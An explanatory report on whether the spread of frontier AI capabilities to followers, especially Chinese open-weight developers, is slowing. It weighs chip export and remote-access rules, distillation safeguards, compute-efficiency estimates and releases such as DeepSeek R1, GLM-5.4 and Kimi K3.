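# Signals that the diffusion of frontier AI capabilities is slowing

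## What it means for frontier AI to spread, and how it does

A frontier AI capability first appears in one company's model and diffuses as other companies, institutions and individuals acquire it. The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models at a given date, though outsiders can compare only released models. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that measures progress in AI, American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023, and Chinese models have followed seven months behind on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. If diffusion were slowing, gaps like these would be getting longer.

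People watch for a slowdown because wide diffusion makes it harder for a few actors to hold the strongest AI alone. Those who worry most about such concentration see a slowdown as a warning. The Brookings commentary *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns of an "overconcentration of power" if a handful of providers come to dominate. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists the spread of power beyond a few countries and laboratories as a benefit of publishing models, but cautions that publication also helps people who want to misuse them.

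### Weights, training and access

A modern AI model consists largely of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these weights. In pretraining, the developer runs an immense amount of text and other material through the model and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science of advanced AI. In reinforcement learning (RL), which usually comes afterwards, the developer has the model attempt tasks and adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that score well. Many recent gains have come from RL and from letting models work longer on each problem, writing out intermediate text, called the reasoning trace, before they answer.

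Developers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it took, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, according to Ben Cottier's *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*. Three years later, GPT-4 took more than 10^25. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

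A trained model's weights are stored in a file. If a company keeps the file private, the model is closed, and customers use it through a chat window or an API, which lets their software send requests to the company's computers and get answers back. If the company posts the file for anyone to download, the model is open-weight, and others can run it on their own machines and retrain it for their own purposes. Many people call such models "open source", but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) object in *Beyond the Binary* that the term overstates their openness, because many releases leave out the training data or the full code. Without these, a downloader can use and alter the model but could not recreate it from scratch.

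Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can gain much of the teacher's ability at low cost, but the method needs an existing teacher, so it cannot advance the frontier by itself.

### Building, running and buying

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier's 2022 study of GPT-3 and eight similar models for Rethink Priorities, defines diffusion as the spread among actors of artifacts such as trained models, code, datasets and insights about algorithms. Some people who gain access to a capability can build it themselves, some can run it on machines they control, and some can only buy it as a service.

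Far more people could run a model like GPT-3 than could build one. Two years after GPT-3's publication, Cottier was 85% confident that the only known builders of comparable models were companies that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million in capital, sometimes working with universities or state bodies. He put the computing cost of developing GPT-3, including failed attempts, at about $49 million, with a range of $15 million to $130 million. He estimated that hundreds to thousands of people could run such a model after Meta shared the weights of its OPT-175B with approved researchers in May 2022 and a research collaboration called BigScience posted its BLOOM model for anyone to download. A user could generate 150 million English words by running BLOOM for a day at a computing cost of about $240, but this required a strong computer-science graduate and three months of preparation.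 Generating the same amount of text through OpenAI's API cost about $4,000 and took almost no skill.

Downloading a model is also easier than running it. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Cottier had calculated that GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, take up 350 gigabytes, while the best machine-learning chip of 2022 held 80. By the same calculation, Kimi K3 takes up 5.6 terabytes and would need 70 of those chips just to hold it. Compressing each parameter to four bits would still leave 1.4 terabytes. Many users will therefore pay a hosting company for access to a model of this size, much as they would pay for a closed model, but with more providers to choose from.

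The three forms can move in opposite directions. Cottier notes that people who only want to use a capability have less reason to develop it once they can buy access through an API. Buying then widens while building narrows. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model able to find hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and restricted who could use it. Such a restriction narrows buying but may leave rivals' efforts to build untouched. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* discusses whether restricting access to one provider's model controls the capability itself or only who can use it easily. A claim that diffusion is slowing is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which form is meant.

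### Catching up with a moving target

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a simple model of building. An investment of i dollars buys f_h(i) operations at current chip prices, and the algorithms of the day, f_a, turn those operations into performance p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve with time, so a fixed level of performance gets cheaper and a fixed budget buys more performance. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect lets smaller developers reach what was previously frontier performance, while the performance effect has let the largest investors advance further. Because every capability can become widely available even if the leaders stay permanently ahead, the quantity to watch is how long each capability takes to spread.

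In the model, that time depends on how fast costs fall and how much smaller the rival's budget is. If the cost of reaching a given level halves every d months, a rival whose budget is smaller than the leader's by a factor of r arrives d × log₂(r) months later. In the paper's examples, computing power per dollar doubles about every 24 months, and better algorithms halve the operations needed for an image-recognition task every nine months. Together these halve the cost roughly every six and a half months, so a rival with a tenth of the leader's budget would arrive about 22 months later.

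Actual followers do much better than that. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the compute gap between the leaders and many Chinese and open-weight developers at around tenfold, yet these developers have trailed by months. One reason may be that image recognition is a poor guide to language models. Another is that followers do not have to pay to rediscover everything themselves.

### Five routes

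Published weights are the most direct route, since the whole trained model moves in a single download. Tse and colleagues stress that a developer can open a closed model later but nobody can close it again. This route can therefore slow only if developers withhold the weights of new models. Publication also gives away some know-how. *Geopolitical considerations*, a report by the US government agency NTIA, notes that leading laboratories had built models of similar ability using the architecture and training process of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta.

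Distillation works on closed models too, as long as someone sells access to their outputs. If a developer reserves its best model for itself or for selected customers, a possibility Epoch AI raises, it shuts out both other buyers and would-be distillers.

Methods spread through papers and people. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues concluded that efficiency improvements were by then spreading mainly through employees switching companies. Even so, knowing that something works can be enough to prompt others to pursue it. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information.

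A developer that cannot buy or import enough chips can rent computing power. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists overseas data centres alongside chip smuggling and distillation as ways Chinese developers build their models (CNAS, 2026).

Cheap hosted access lets more people use AI models without giving them the ability to build their own. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, argues in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less than the most advanced ones.

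| Route | Form it mainly widens | What outsiders can watch |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Running | Whether leading developers still post weights, and how late; government limits on release or export |
| Distillation | Building | Hidden reasoning traces; account bans, contract terms and sanctions |
| Published methods and moving staff | Building | How much technical reports disclose; researchers' job changes |
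| Rented computing power | Building and running | Rules on remote access to chips; how much compute RL demands |
| Cheap hosted access | Buying | Price for a given level of capability; limits on who may buy |

Theft of weights is a further route, which Pilz and colleagues also discuss, but outsiders will rarely see it happen.

### Early signals and outcome measures

Most entries in the table are early signals, observations that should change before diffusion itself does. One example is the US Commerce Department's interim rule on remote access, released on November 16, 2026, which CNAS describes as concerning Chinese companies' remote use of computing power. Outcome measures record diffusion directly. The standard example is Epoch AI's lag, the time between a closed model reaching a given score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score, and an open-weight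 model reaching the same score. The lag has averaged four months since January 2026.

The rule can affect the lag only through several steps. A developer first has to lose computing power it would otherwise have rented. Its next training run then has to start late or shrink, and that run may last about three months, the figure Epoch AI uses for illustration. Any effect can appear in the lag only after the resulting model is out and evaluators have tested it. The rule may not affect the lag if the developer finds other chips or learns to train with fewer.

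Outcome measures are also slow because the full length of a lag is unknown until the follower catches up. If a closed model sets a new level in June and no open-weight model has matched it by December, an observer knows only that the lag exceeds six months. An average of completed catch-ups omits the pending cases, so it would understate the lag early in a real slowdown.

### Four questions for judging a signal

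A signal can cause slower spread or merely accompany it. Cottier separates mechanisms, the final means by which an actor acquires something, from factors that help a mechanism along, such as more computing power. A signal slows the spread when it blocks a mechanism or reduces a factor that followers are short of. In the GPT-3 cases, he judged access to compute to be the main obstacle and expertise the second, which is a reason to take chip rules seriously. A company's decision to stop publishing weights is harder to interpret. It delays everyone who relied on the company's models if those were the best that anyone could download, but it leaves the frontier of downloadable models unchanged if another developer's open model is already better.

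Signals differ in how much warning they give. A rule may precede its effects by a year, while a price change affects what people can buy the same day. Earlier signals tend to be less reliable because there is more time for something else to intervene.

Outsiders can measure diffusion only in part, because prices and posted weights are public but total computing budgets mostly are not. Epoch AI says it has too little data on those budgets. Publication dates can also mislead. DeepMind had produced Gopher, a model better than GPT-3, by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, but Cottier estimates that DeepMind delayed its own publication by nine months. Anyone timing the catch-up from public announcements would have put it at least nine months too late. The frontier itself is also hard to date, since a company may be using a model internally that nobody outside has tested.

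The most common rival explanation for a widening gap between the leading laboratory and the rest is the timing of research advances. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agentic work (carrying out longer tasks with tools). At the start of each era one laboratory jumps ahead, and others then identify the advance, reverse-engineer it and catch up. A comparison made just after such a jump will show a wider gap even if every route of diffusion is as open as before. One made late in an era can hide the fact that a route has begun to close.

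## The case that diffusion is slowing

Each research advance opens a temporary gap between leading developers and followers. People who argue that diffusion is slowing claim that followers are losing the means they used to close earlier gaps. Leading developers disclose less about their methods and guard their models' outputs more closely. The US government restricts chip exports, and the Chinese government may soon restrict model weights. Different writers have made different parts of this case, beginning before most of these restrictions existed.

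### Forecasts of a longer lag

In February 2024 the NTIA asked the public how long open-weight models took to match closed ones and whether that time would change. Caleb Withers of CNAS answered in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024) that the lag might grow. If spending trends continued, he wrote, training a leading model would cost more than $1 billion within a few years, and several labs would have to drop out, especially those that gave up income by publishing weights. He pointed to the French company Mistral, which had published the weights of its earlier flagship models but sold Mistral Large only through online interfaces and APIs. Its chief executive asked for patience, explaining that 1,500 Nvidia H100 chips had "only got us that far".

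Withers also expected imitation to slow as developers became more secretive about their methods. A rival could roughly copy GPT-3's training data because most of it was public text, but newer models would depend more on data that a developer had to buy or generate. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were also selling smaller, cheaper versions of their best models, which eroded open models' price advantage.

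Withers said only that these pressures "may contribute" to a wider gap, and so far the average lag has not grown. Epoch AI puts it at four months since January 2026. Followers seem to have avoided much of the cost he had in mind. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) cites an estimate of about $200 million for training a frontier open-weight model in 2026, while Withers expected leading models to cost more than five times as much.

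DeepSeek, a major Chinese developer of open-weight models, nevertheless wrote in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) that "the performance gap between closed-source and open-source models appears to be widening", especially on complex tasks. It blamed the standard form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each piece of text to the others, because the computation required grows with the square of the text's length. The company also thought that open developers used too little computing power for post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes RL. It found open models weaker as agents, particularly at following instructions and handling unfamiliar tasks.

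DeepSeek then presented its new model as a remedy. The model relates each piece of text to 2,048 selected others instead of all of them. DeepSeek spent more than 10% of the pretraining cost on post-training and generated 85,000 practice tasks. It claimed that the model performed about as well as GPT-5 on reasoning tests and that a variant matched Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. This achievement looks larger if the gap was widening, but the researchers gave no measurements of the gap over time. Their remark about post-training is more useful because it identifies computing power as something open developers were short of.

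### What followers use in place of compute

Leading Chinese AI founders estimate that a shortage of computing power leaves China roughly two years behind the United States (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). That is close to the 22 months in Pilz and colleagues' cost model, but open-weight models, the best of which are largely Chinese, trail by only months.

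Those who expect a slowdown attribute the difference to cheap substitutes for compute: distillation, published weights and methods, and chips rented abroad. Openness also brought Chinese companies users and trust. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) calls openness their "secret sauce" as fast followers.

All these substitutes are now under pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic have been detecting and blocking distillation. The US rule on remote access, which took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licences for renting large amounts of computing power. In October, Beijing published draft export controls on AI technology. Vivek Chilukuri's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (CNAS) interprets the draft as a possible turn away from Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. The secrecy that Withers described in 2024 continues.

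The case for a slowdown applies to building and running frontier models, but not to buying access to them. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* points out that the Chinese draft would require licenses for transfers of weights but leave foreigners free to use the same models through an API.

### How one restriction strengthens another

Losing both chips and access to a stronger model can delay a developer by more than the two separate delays combined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's chips can do 100 units of work a month. Its next model takes 600 units if a stronger model supplies the training examples, and 900 if the developer has to generate and check them itself. Losing the stronger model lengthens the job from six months to nine, and losing half the chips lengthens it from six months to 12. Losing both lengthens it to 18 months, three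 more than the separate delays would suggest, because the developer needs more computing power and has less of it. A real company would probably train a smaller model or wait for more efficient methods rather than accept an 18-month job. It would then release on time, but with a model further behind the frontier.

Restrictions also lead to more restrictions. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the leading American laboratories do not publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. Followers therefore lose models they could have built on or distilled. The same would happen if Chinese companies stopped publishing their models, since anyone can distil a downloaded model on private machines, where its developer cannot cut off access.

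A company that can no longer save money by distilling must spend more on each model, which also gives it a stronger reason to charge for access before publishing the weights, or to withhold them.

Catching up with the frontier can itself lead to restrictions. The Wire China argues that as Chinese models approach the frontier, publishing their weights spreads powerful capabilities beyond Beijing's control. The thresholds in China's draft export controls reflect that concern. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, lists a training run of 10^26 FLOP, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten. A Chinese developer that caught up would probably meet at least one of them.

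This last link is the least certain. The controls were still a draft in October, and The Indian Express notes that open-weight models already in wide use would get automatic licences. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, says Beijing is not cutting off the supply now but is showing that it could. Distillation and the use of rented chips are already under pressure, so the evidence for a slowdown has to come mainly from there.

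### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

The most direct evidence is a Reuters report of November 26, 2026, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. It concerns two of China's main open-weight developers, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and Moonshot AI. All of its sources on the companies' plans were anonymous.

Two people told Reuters that Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One of them said this was partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. The same person said Z.ai had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but that the new US rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

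Moonshot rents the computing power it uses to train its models and prefers overseas providers, according to a person with knowledge of its operations. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. The company expects the interval between releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely, the person said, because capacity inside China could not replace it. The person estimated that Kimi K4 could be delayed until around the middle of 2027.

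Moonshot has stepped up efforts to rent computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, a separate person said. A week earlier, The Information, a technology news site, had reported that Moonshot had scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Reuters was told that safeguards against distillation have also slowed Moonshot, and that it began distilling from Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to distil.

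None of the companies confirmed this, and Z.ai, Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters. Moonshot had told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's performance gains came from the company's own changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation.

The report mixes past events with its sources' forecasts. Z.ai's missed date and the slowing that the sources attribute to safeguards have already happened. The delays they attribute to the compute rule are all forecasts, and the one for Moonshot assumes a complete loss of overseas access. The rule requires licences, which the US government may grant.

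The cause of Z.ai's delay is also uncertain. GLM-5.5 has roughly three trillion parameters, four times as many as the model on which Z.ai built its previous releases, and an increase of that size could delay a company that had no distillation problem. Someone close to a late project may prefer to blame outside pressure. The delay may also be short. On November 23, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *AI进化速递* (2026) that Z.ai's new three-trillion-parameter model could arrive the following month.

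### A new model in the same week

On the day of Yicai's report, Z.ai released a different model, GLM-5.4, with a new design but the same size as before, about 750 billion parameters. According to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表* (2026), the model passes its input through 28 of its layers twice, which deepens the processing without adding parameters. Z.ai says this makes it as capable as a model with two to three trillion parameters.

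The claim needs independent testing. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* noted that Z.ai had published no benchmark results with the launch, and the company admits that the model tends to reason for too long. In one early outside test, GLM-5.4 took 431 minutes, compared with 109 for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and used about 15 times as many tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Z.ai may have saved money by making the model smaller but spend more each time someone uses it.

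GLM-5.4 is ambiguous evidence that diffusion is slowing. Z.ai may have built it on an older model as a stopgap because the larger one was not ready. It may equally show that a company short of chips can keep improving through better designs, as one would expect if the shortage slowed followers less than supporters of the restrictions hope.

The release of GLM-5.4 looks like a step back for people who want to run frontier models themselves. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reported that subscribers to Z.ai's Coding Plan got the model at once. But Z.ai promised the weights only after further safety work and gave no date.

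### How two analysts read the evidence

In December the US broadcaster VOA asked Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow who specializes in Chinese technology, about the reported delays. He said safeguards against distillation hurt some Chinese laboratories sooner because they interfere with the post-training behind intermediate releases, while limits on remote computing power would have a major effect on the large pretraining runs that new flagship models need. He expects the performance gap with the leading American models to widen in the near term.

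Z.ai's experience in November fits this distinction only loosely. The company released its intermediate model but delayed its flagship, reportedly in part because of the safeguards that Chan associates with intermediate releases. Flagships also go through post-training, so the two accounts are compatible, but the delay alone does not confirm his timetable.

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expects the effect to differ by developer. He said Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips, while others combine Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with the Chinese company Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether such systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers.

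His point limits what a delay at Moonshot could show, because the lag might hardly change if DeepSeek or Zhipu kept up. Chan adds that, in the longer run, developers that have adapted to Chinese chips will have a head start, and the shift could leave the Chinese industry less exposed to foreign restrictions. A gap that widens in 2027 could therefore narrow again later.

### What should happen in 2027

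If diffusion is slowing for the reasons given here, several things should follow, most of which outsiders can check within months.

| What to watch | Expected if diffusion is slowing | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 | Z.ai releases it well into 2027 | Z.ai releases it by the end of 2026 or soon after |
| Moonshot's next major model | Nothing until about mid-2027 | A release around January 2027, on the usual schedule |
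| Overseas data centres serving Chinese companies | Operators cut them off after February 17, 2027, when some existing providers need US permission to continue | The US government grants most licences, or Moonshot finds enough capacity elsewhere |
| Weights of Z.ai's new models | Z.ai withholds them for many months | Z.ai publishes them within weeks, as it did with GLM-5.3 |
| The best closed model's ECI score at the end of 2026 | No open-weight model has matched it by the end of July 2027 | An open-weight model matches it by about the end of April, in line with the recent four-month average |

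The ECI comparison matters most, because the other rows concern individual companies or the causes of a slowdown. A miss in July would mean that open-weight models lag by at least seven months at that level of capability. That alone could reflect a research advance that had not yet spread, so the case for a slowdown would also require open-weight models to stay that far behind through the second half of the year.

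Chan proposes another test, which is how well Chinese models trained entirely on Chinese chips perform. If computing power is the constraint he and Triolo describe, those models should trail the American leaders in 2027 by more than Chinese models trained on Nvidia chips did in 2026. A model trained on Huawei's processors that came within four months of the frontier would be strong evidence that followers had replaced computing power, the most important thing they were losing.

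## The case that diffusion continues

Frontier capabilities may keep spreading about as fast as before, even though many developers are closing their models and followers are losing access to chips and teacher models. One argument is that the lag behind the frontier depends on the best open developer, so closures elsewhere hardly matter. Followers also need much less computing power than the leaders did, and they kept catching up through earlier restrictions.

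### One strong publisher is enough

The lag ends as soon as one developer matches the frontier and publishes its model's weights. In a hypothetical example, five developers each take a different length of time to match a new closed model. A, B, C and D are in one country and E is in another.

| Developer | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months needed to match the closed model | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 12 |

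The lag is four months if all five developers publish, and it stays at four if B, C, D and E all stop. If only A stops, it rises to five months. The average of the five times, 7.4 months, does not affect the lag.

In practice nobody knows beforehand who will be first. Suppose instead that each developer is equally likely to need any time between four and ten months, independently of the others. If n of them publish, the expected wait for the first is 4 + 6/(n + 1) months. The wait is five months with five publishers, six with two and seven with one, so if four of the five stopped publishing, the lag would grow by only two months on average.

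The lead among open-weight models has passed between several developers. Meta held it in mid-2024 with Llama 3.1, but DeepSeek had taken over by the time Meta released the disappointing Llama 4. In November 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2025) found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model. CAISI (2026) judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it appeared in June 2026. Moonshot overtook it a month later with Kimi K3.

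The argument's weak point is its assumption that developers decide independently. If the country where A, B, C and D work forbids publication, the lag jumps from four months to 12 at once. Beijing's draft export controls could have a similar effect, since most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind also offer open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, so the supply would not stop, but users would have to fall back on weaker models.

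### Why following costs less than leading

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability as developers improve their methods and data. Catch-up algorithmic progress is this fall for capabilities that some model has already reached, including what followers gain from the leaders' methods and outputs.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year. The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

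C = k log F + b

Here k is the capability gained from more compute when the training recipe stays the same, and b is the quality of the recipe. The average k was 0.168 across three families of Meta models (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), each with four sizes trained in the same way. This value was used to calculate b for other models, and among the most capable ones b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

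The range around that figure is one to 50. Llama gives about fivefold, Llama 2 about fourfold, and Llama 3.1 20-fold. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. When they followed the models with the best recipe at each date, instead of the most capable models, the estimate rose to ninefold, with a range of three to 40.

A more direct method produced higher estimates. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, used it in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper sorts models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score level, it fits a line through the models that set a new record for the least training compute. The compute needed to reach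 a given level fell by a median of 16-fold a year, and by about 60-fold in an average that gave more weight to the levels with better data.

Pilz and colleagues' cost model converts these rates into waiting times. The last column again assumes a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Follower's wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 4.6 months | 15 months |
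| MIRI, median | 16× | 2.9 months | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 2 months | 7 months |

The two teams were partly measuring different things. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models to isolate the compute used in the final training run, while MIRI included them because followers do use existing models to train new ones. MIRI's choice makes more sense for questions about diffusion.

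Its method is also more fragile. Only the model trained with the least compute at each level counts, so one faulty compute estimate can determine the trend, and the results for single levels ranged from about twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year. MIRI also scored reasoning models at their highest effort, which moves some of the compute from training to use. One critic, replying under the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, added that newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks. The two sides' forecasts were closer than the headline numbers. For the year to September 2026, the post's author predicted a 20-fold fall in the compute needed for one particular score, and the critic predicted about 13-fold.

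If the true rate of catch-up progress is near tenfold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leaders' compute would match them about a year later. Followers would need nearly half the leaders' compute to keep to the recent average lag of four months. Either the compute gap is much smaller than tenfold for the followers that matter, or benchmark scores overstate their capabilities. Catch-up progress can explain why followers stay within reach, but it does not by itself explain a four-month lag.

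How long catch-up progress lasts depends on its source. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gains may come from better data, with new algorithms contributing less. If followers get much of that data from the outputs of stronger models, then safeguards against distillation would slow catch-up progress, and rates measured up to 2025 would overestimate progress in 2027. If they filter and write their own data instead, the safeguards would matter much less.

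### DeepSeek R1

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI hid the model's raw reasoning traces from users. Just over four months later, on January 20, 2025, DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that reasoned in a similar way. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), and its licence lets people copy and reuse it freely. Technical commentators attributed its low cost to its architecture, heavy use of reinforcement learning and clever engineering under American chip controls.

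The method took four months to spread, but matching o1's performance took longer. SemiAnalysis combined several reasoning tests into one score, with the best model of the period at 100, and found R1 initially 12.1 points behind. An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. At the start of the previous era, the gap between Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo was 35.8 points.

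Other tests were less favourable. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that reward careful thinking over familiar recipes. Eleven months after o1-preview's release, no open-weight model, including the updated R1, had matched o1 on WeirdML. CAISI also found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security. SemiAnalysis even claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. R1 is therefore good evidence that the idea spread despite hidden reasoning traces, but weaker evidence that the whole capability spread in four months.

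### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and began selling access to it the same day. It published the weights on July 27, along with a technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The 11-day delay mattered little for diffusion compared with the model's size. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), and Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 linked accelerators (specialised AI chips).

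K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. Most of them sit in 896 blocks called experts, but the model activates only 16 of these for each token, so it uses only 104 billion parameters per token. Moonshot AI reports in *Kimi K3* (2026) that this design, a new form of attention and better training data make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient at turning compute into capability as K2, released a year earlier. That gain is well below the catch-up rates above. The measures differ, but one would expect a developer improving its own best model to progress more slowly than one repeating what others have done.

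Moonshot AI said K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but consistently beat the other models it tested, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also acknowledged a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with the two leaders. Some of its comparisons are fragile. At launch, it listed K3 at 88.3 and Fable 5 at 84.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a computer's command line. The model card released with the weights lists Fable 5 at 88.0, which removes nearly all of K3's lead.

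Independent tests mostly supported the general claim. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, scored K3 at 57 on its index, three points behind Fable 5 and level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. It also found that K3 made up facts more often. K3 beat Fable 5 in a public ranking of models' ability to build web interfaces, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5*.

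Cybersecurity was the clear exception. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, ExploitBench, models try to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The most capable models managed to run arbitrary code on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3 did so on none. In a simulated break-in at a company, K3 got through an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The institutes turned off the American models' safeguards for these tests, so part of the gap came from abilities that ordinary customers could not buy.

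The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for this pattern. A model trained on another model's answers cannot learn from answers that the other model's developer blocks, so the most restricted skills would spread last. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's gains. However, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has said that the government has information that Moonshot distilled Fable, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Researchers quoted in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) pointed to the lack of evidence for the accusation.

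Whether Moonshot or Kratsios is right, near-frontier capability reached anyone with the hardware to run K3. If Moonshot is right, better safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI should not do much to hold back K3's successor, K4. If Kratsios is right, K3 is partly a product of access that those companies have since tightened, which could make K4 harder to build.

### Earlier restrictions and the catch-up

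R1 and K3 both came out after the United States had restricted chip exports to China and leading developers had stopped explaining how they trained their models. Neither measure had stopped the followers by the summer of 2026.

SemiAnalysis went further that August, arguing that catching up is getting faster. It found that in each era open-weight models took about half as long to match the first closed model as they had in the previous one. In the current agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. The analysts wrote that "nothing stays secret forever," especially with distillation available.

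The direction of that trend is more convincing than its rate. The trend rests on three eras, and a fall from 8.5 months to 4.8 is close to a halving, while a fall to six is not. K3 scored higher on the analysts' own set of benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable 5 for daily work because developers can train models on tasks that closely resemble public tests. They also considered whether longer safety testing had made the closed models look later than they were, but argued that such delays were not new, since GPT-4 was released 218 days after it finished training and Fable about 114 days after.

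Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, also from August 2026, accepts that chip controls gain time and impose costs but argues that they can no longer decide who leads in AI, because developers everywhere now adapt and build on published models. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the previous year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and developers had made more than 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. These numbers show that running and adapting models has spread widely, but they are weaker evidence of who can build a frontier model, which is what the controls aim to limit.

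Moonshot reportedly rents its training compute, preferably abroad. K3 may have depended heavily on that access, which the new US rule restricts, so the model does not show that chip controls are useless. Tom's Hardware inferred from Moonshot's disclosures that it used Nvidia chips made for export and processors from an unnamed second supplier, but the model card mentions export-grade H20 chips in connection with running tests.

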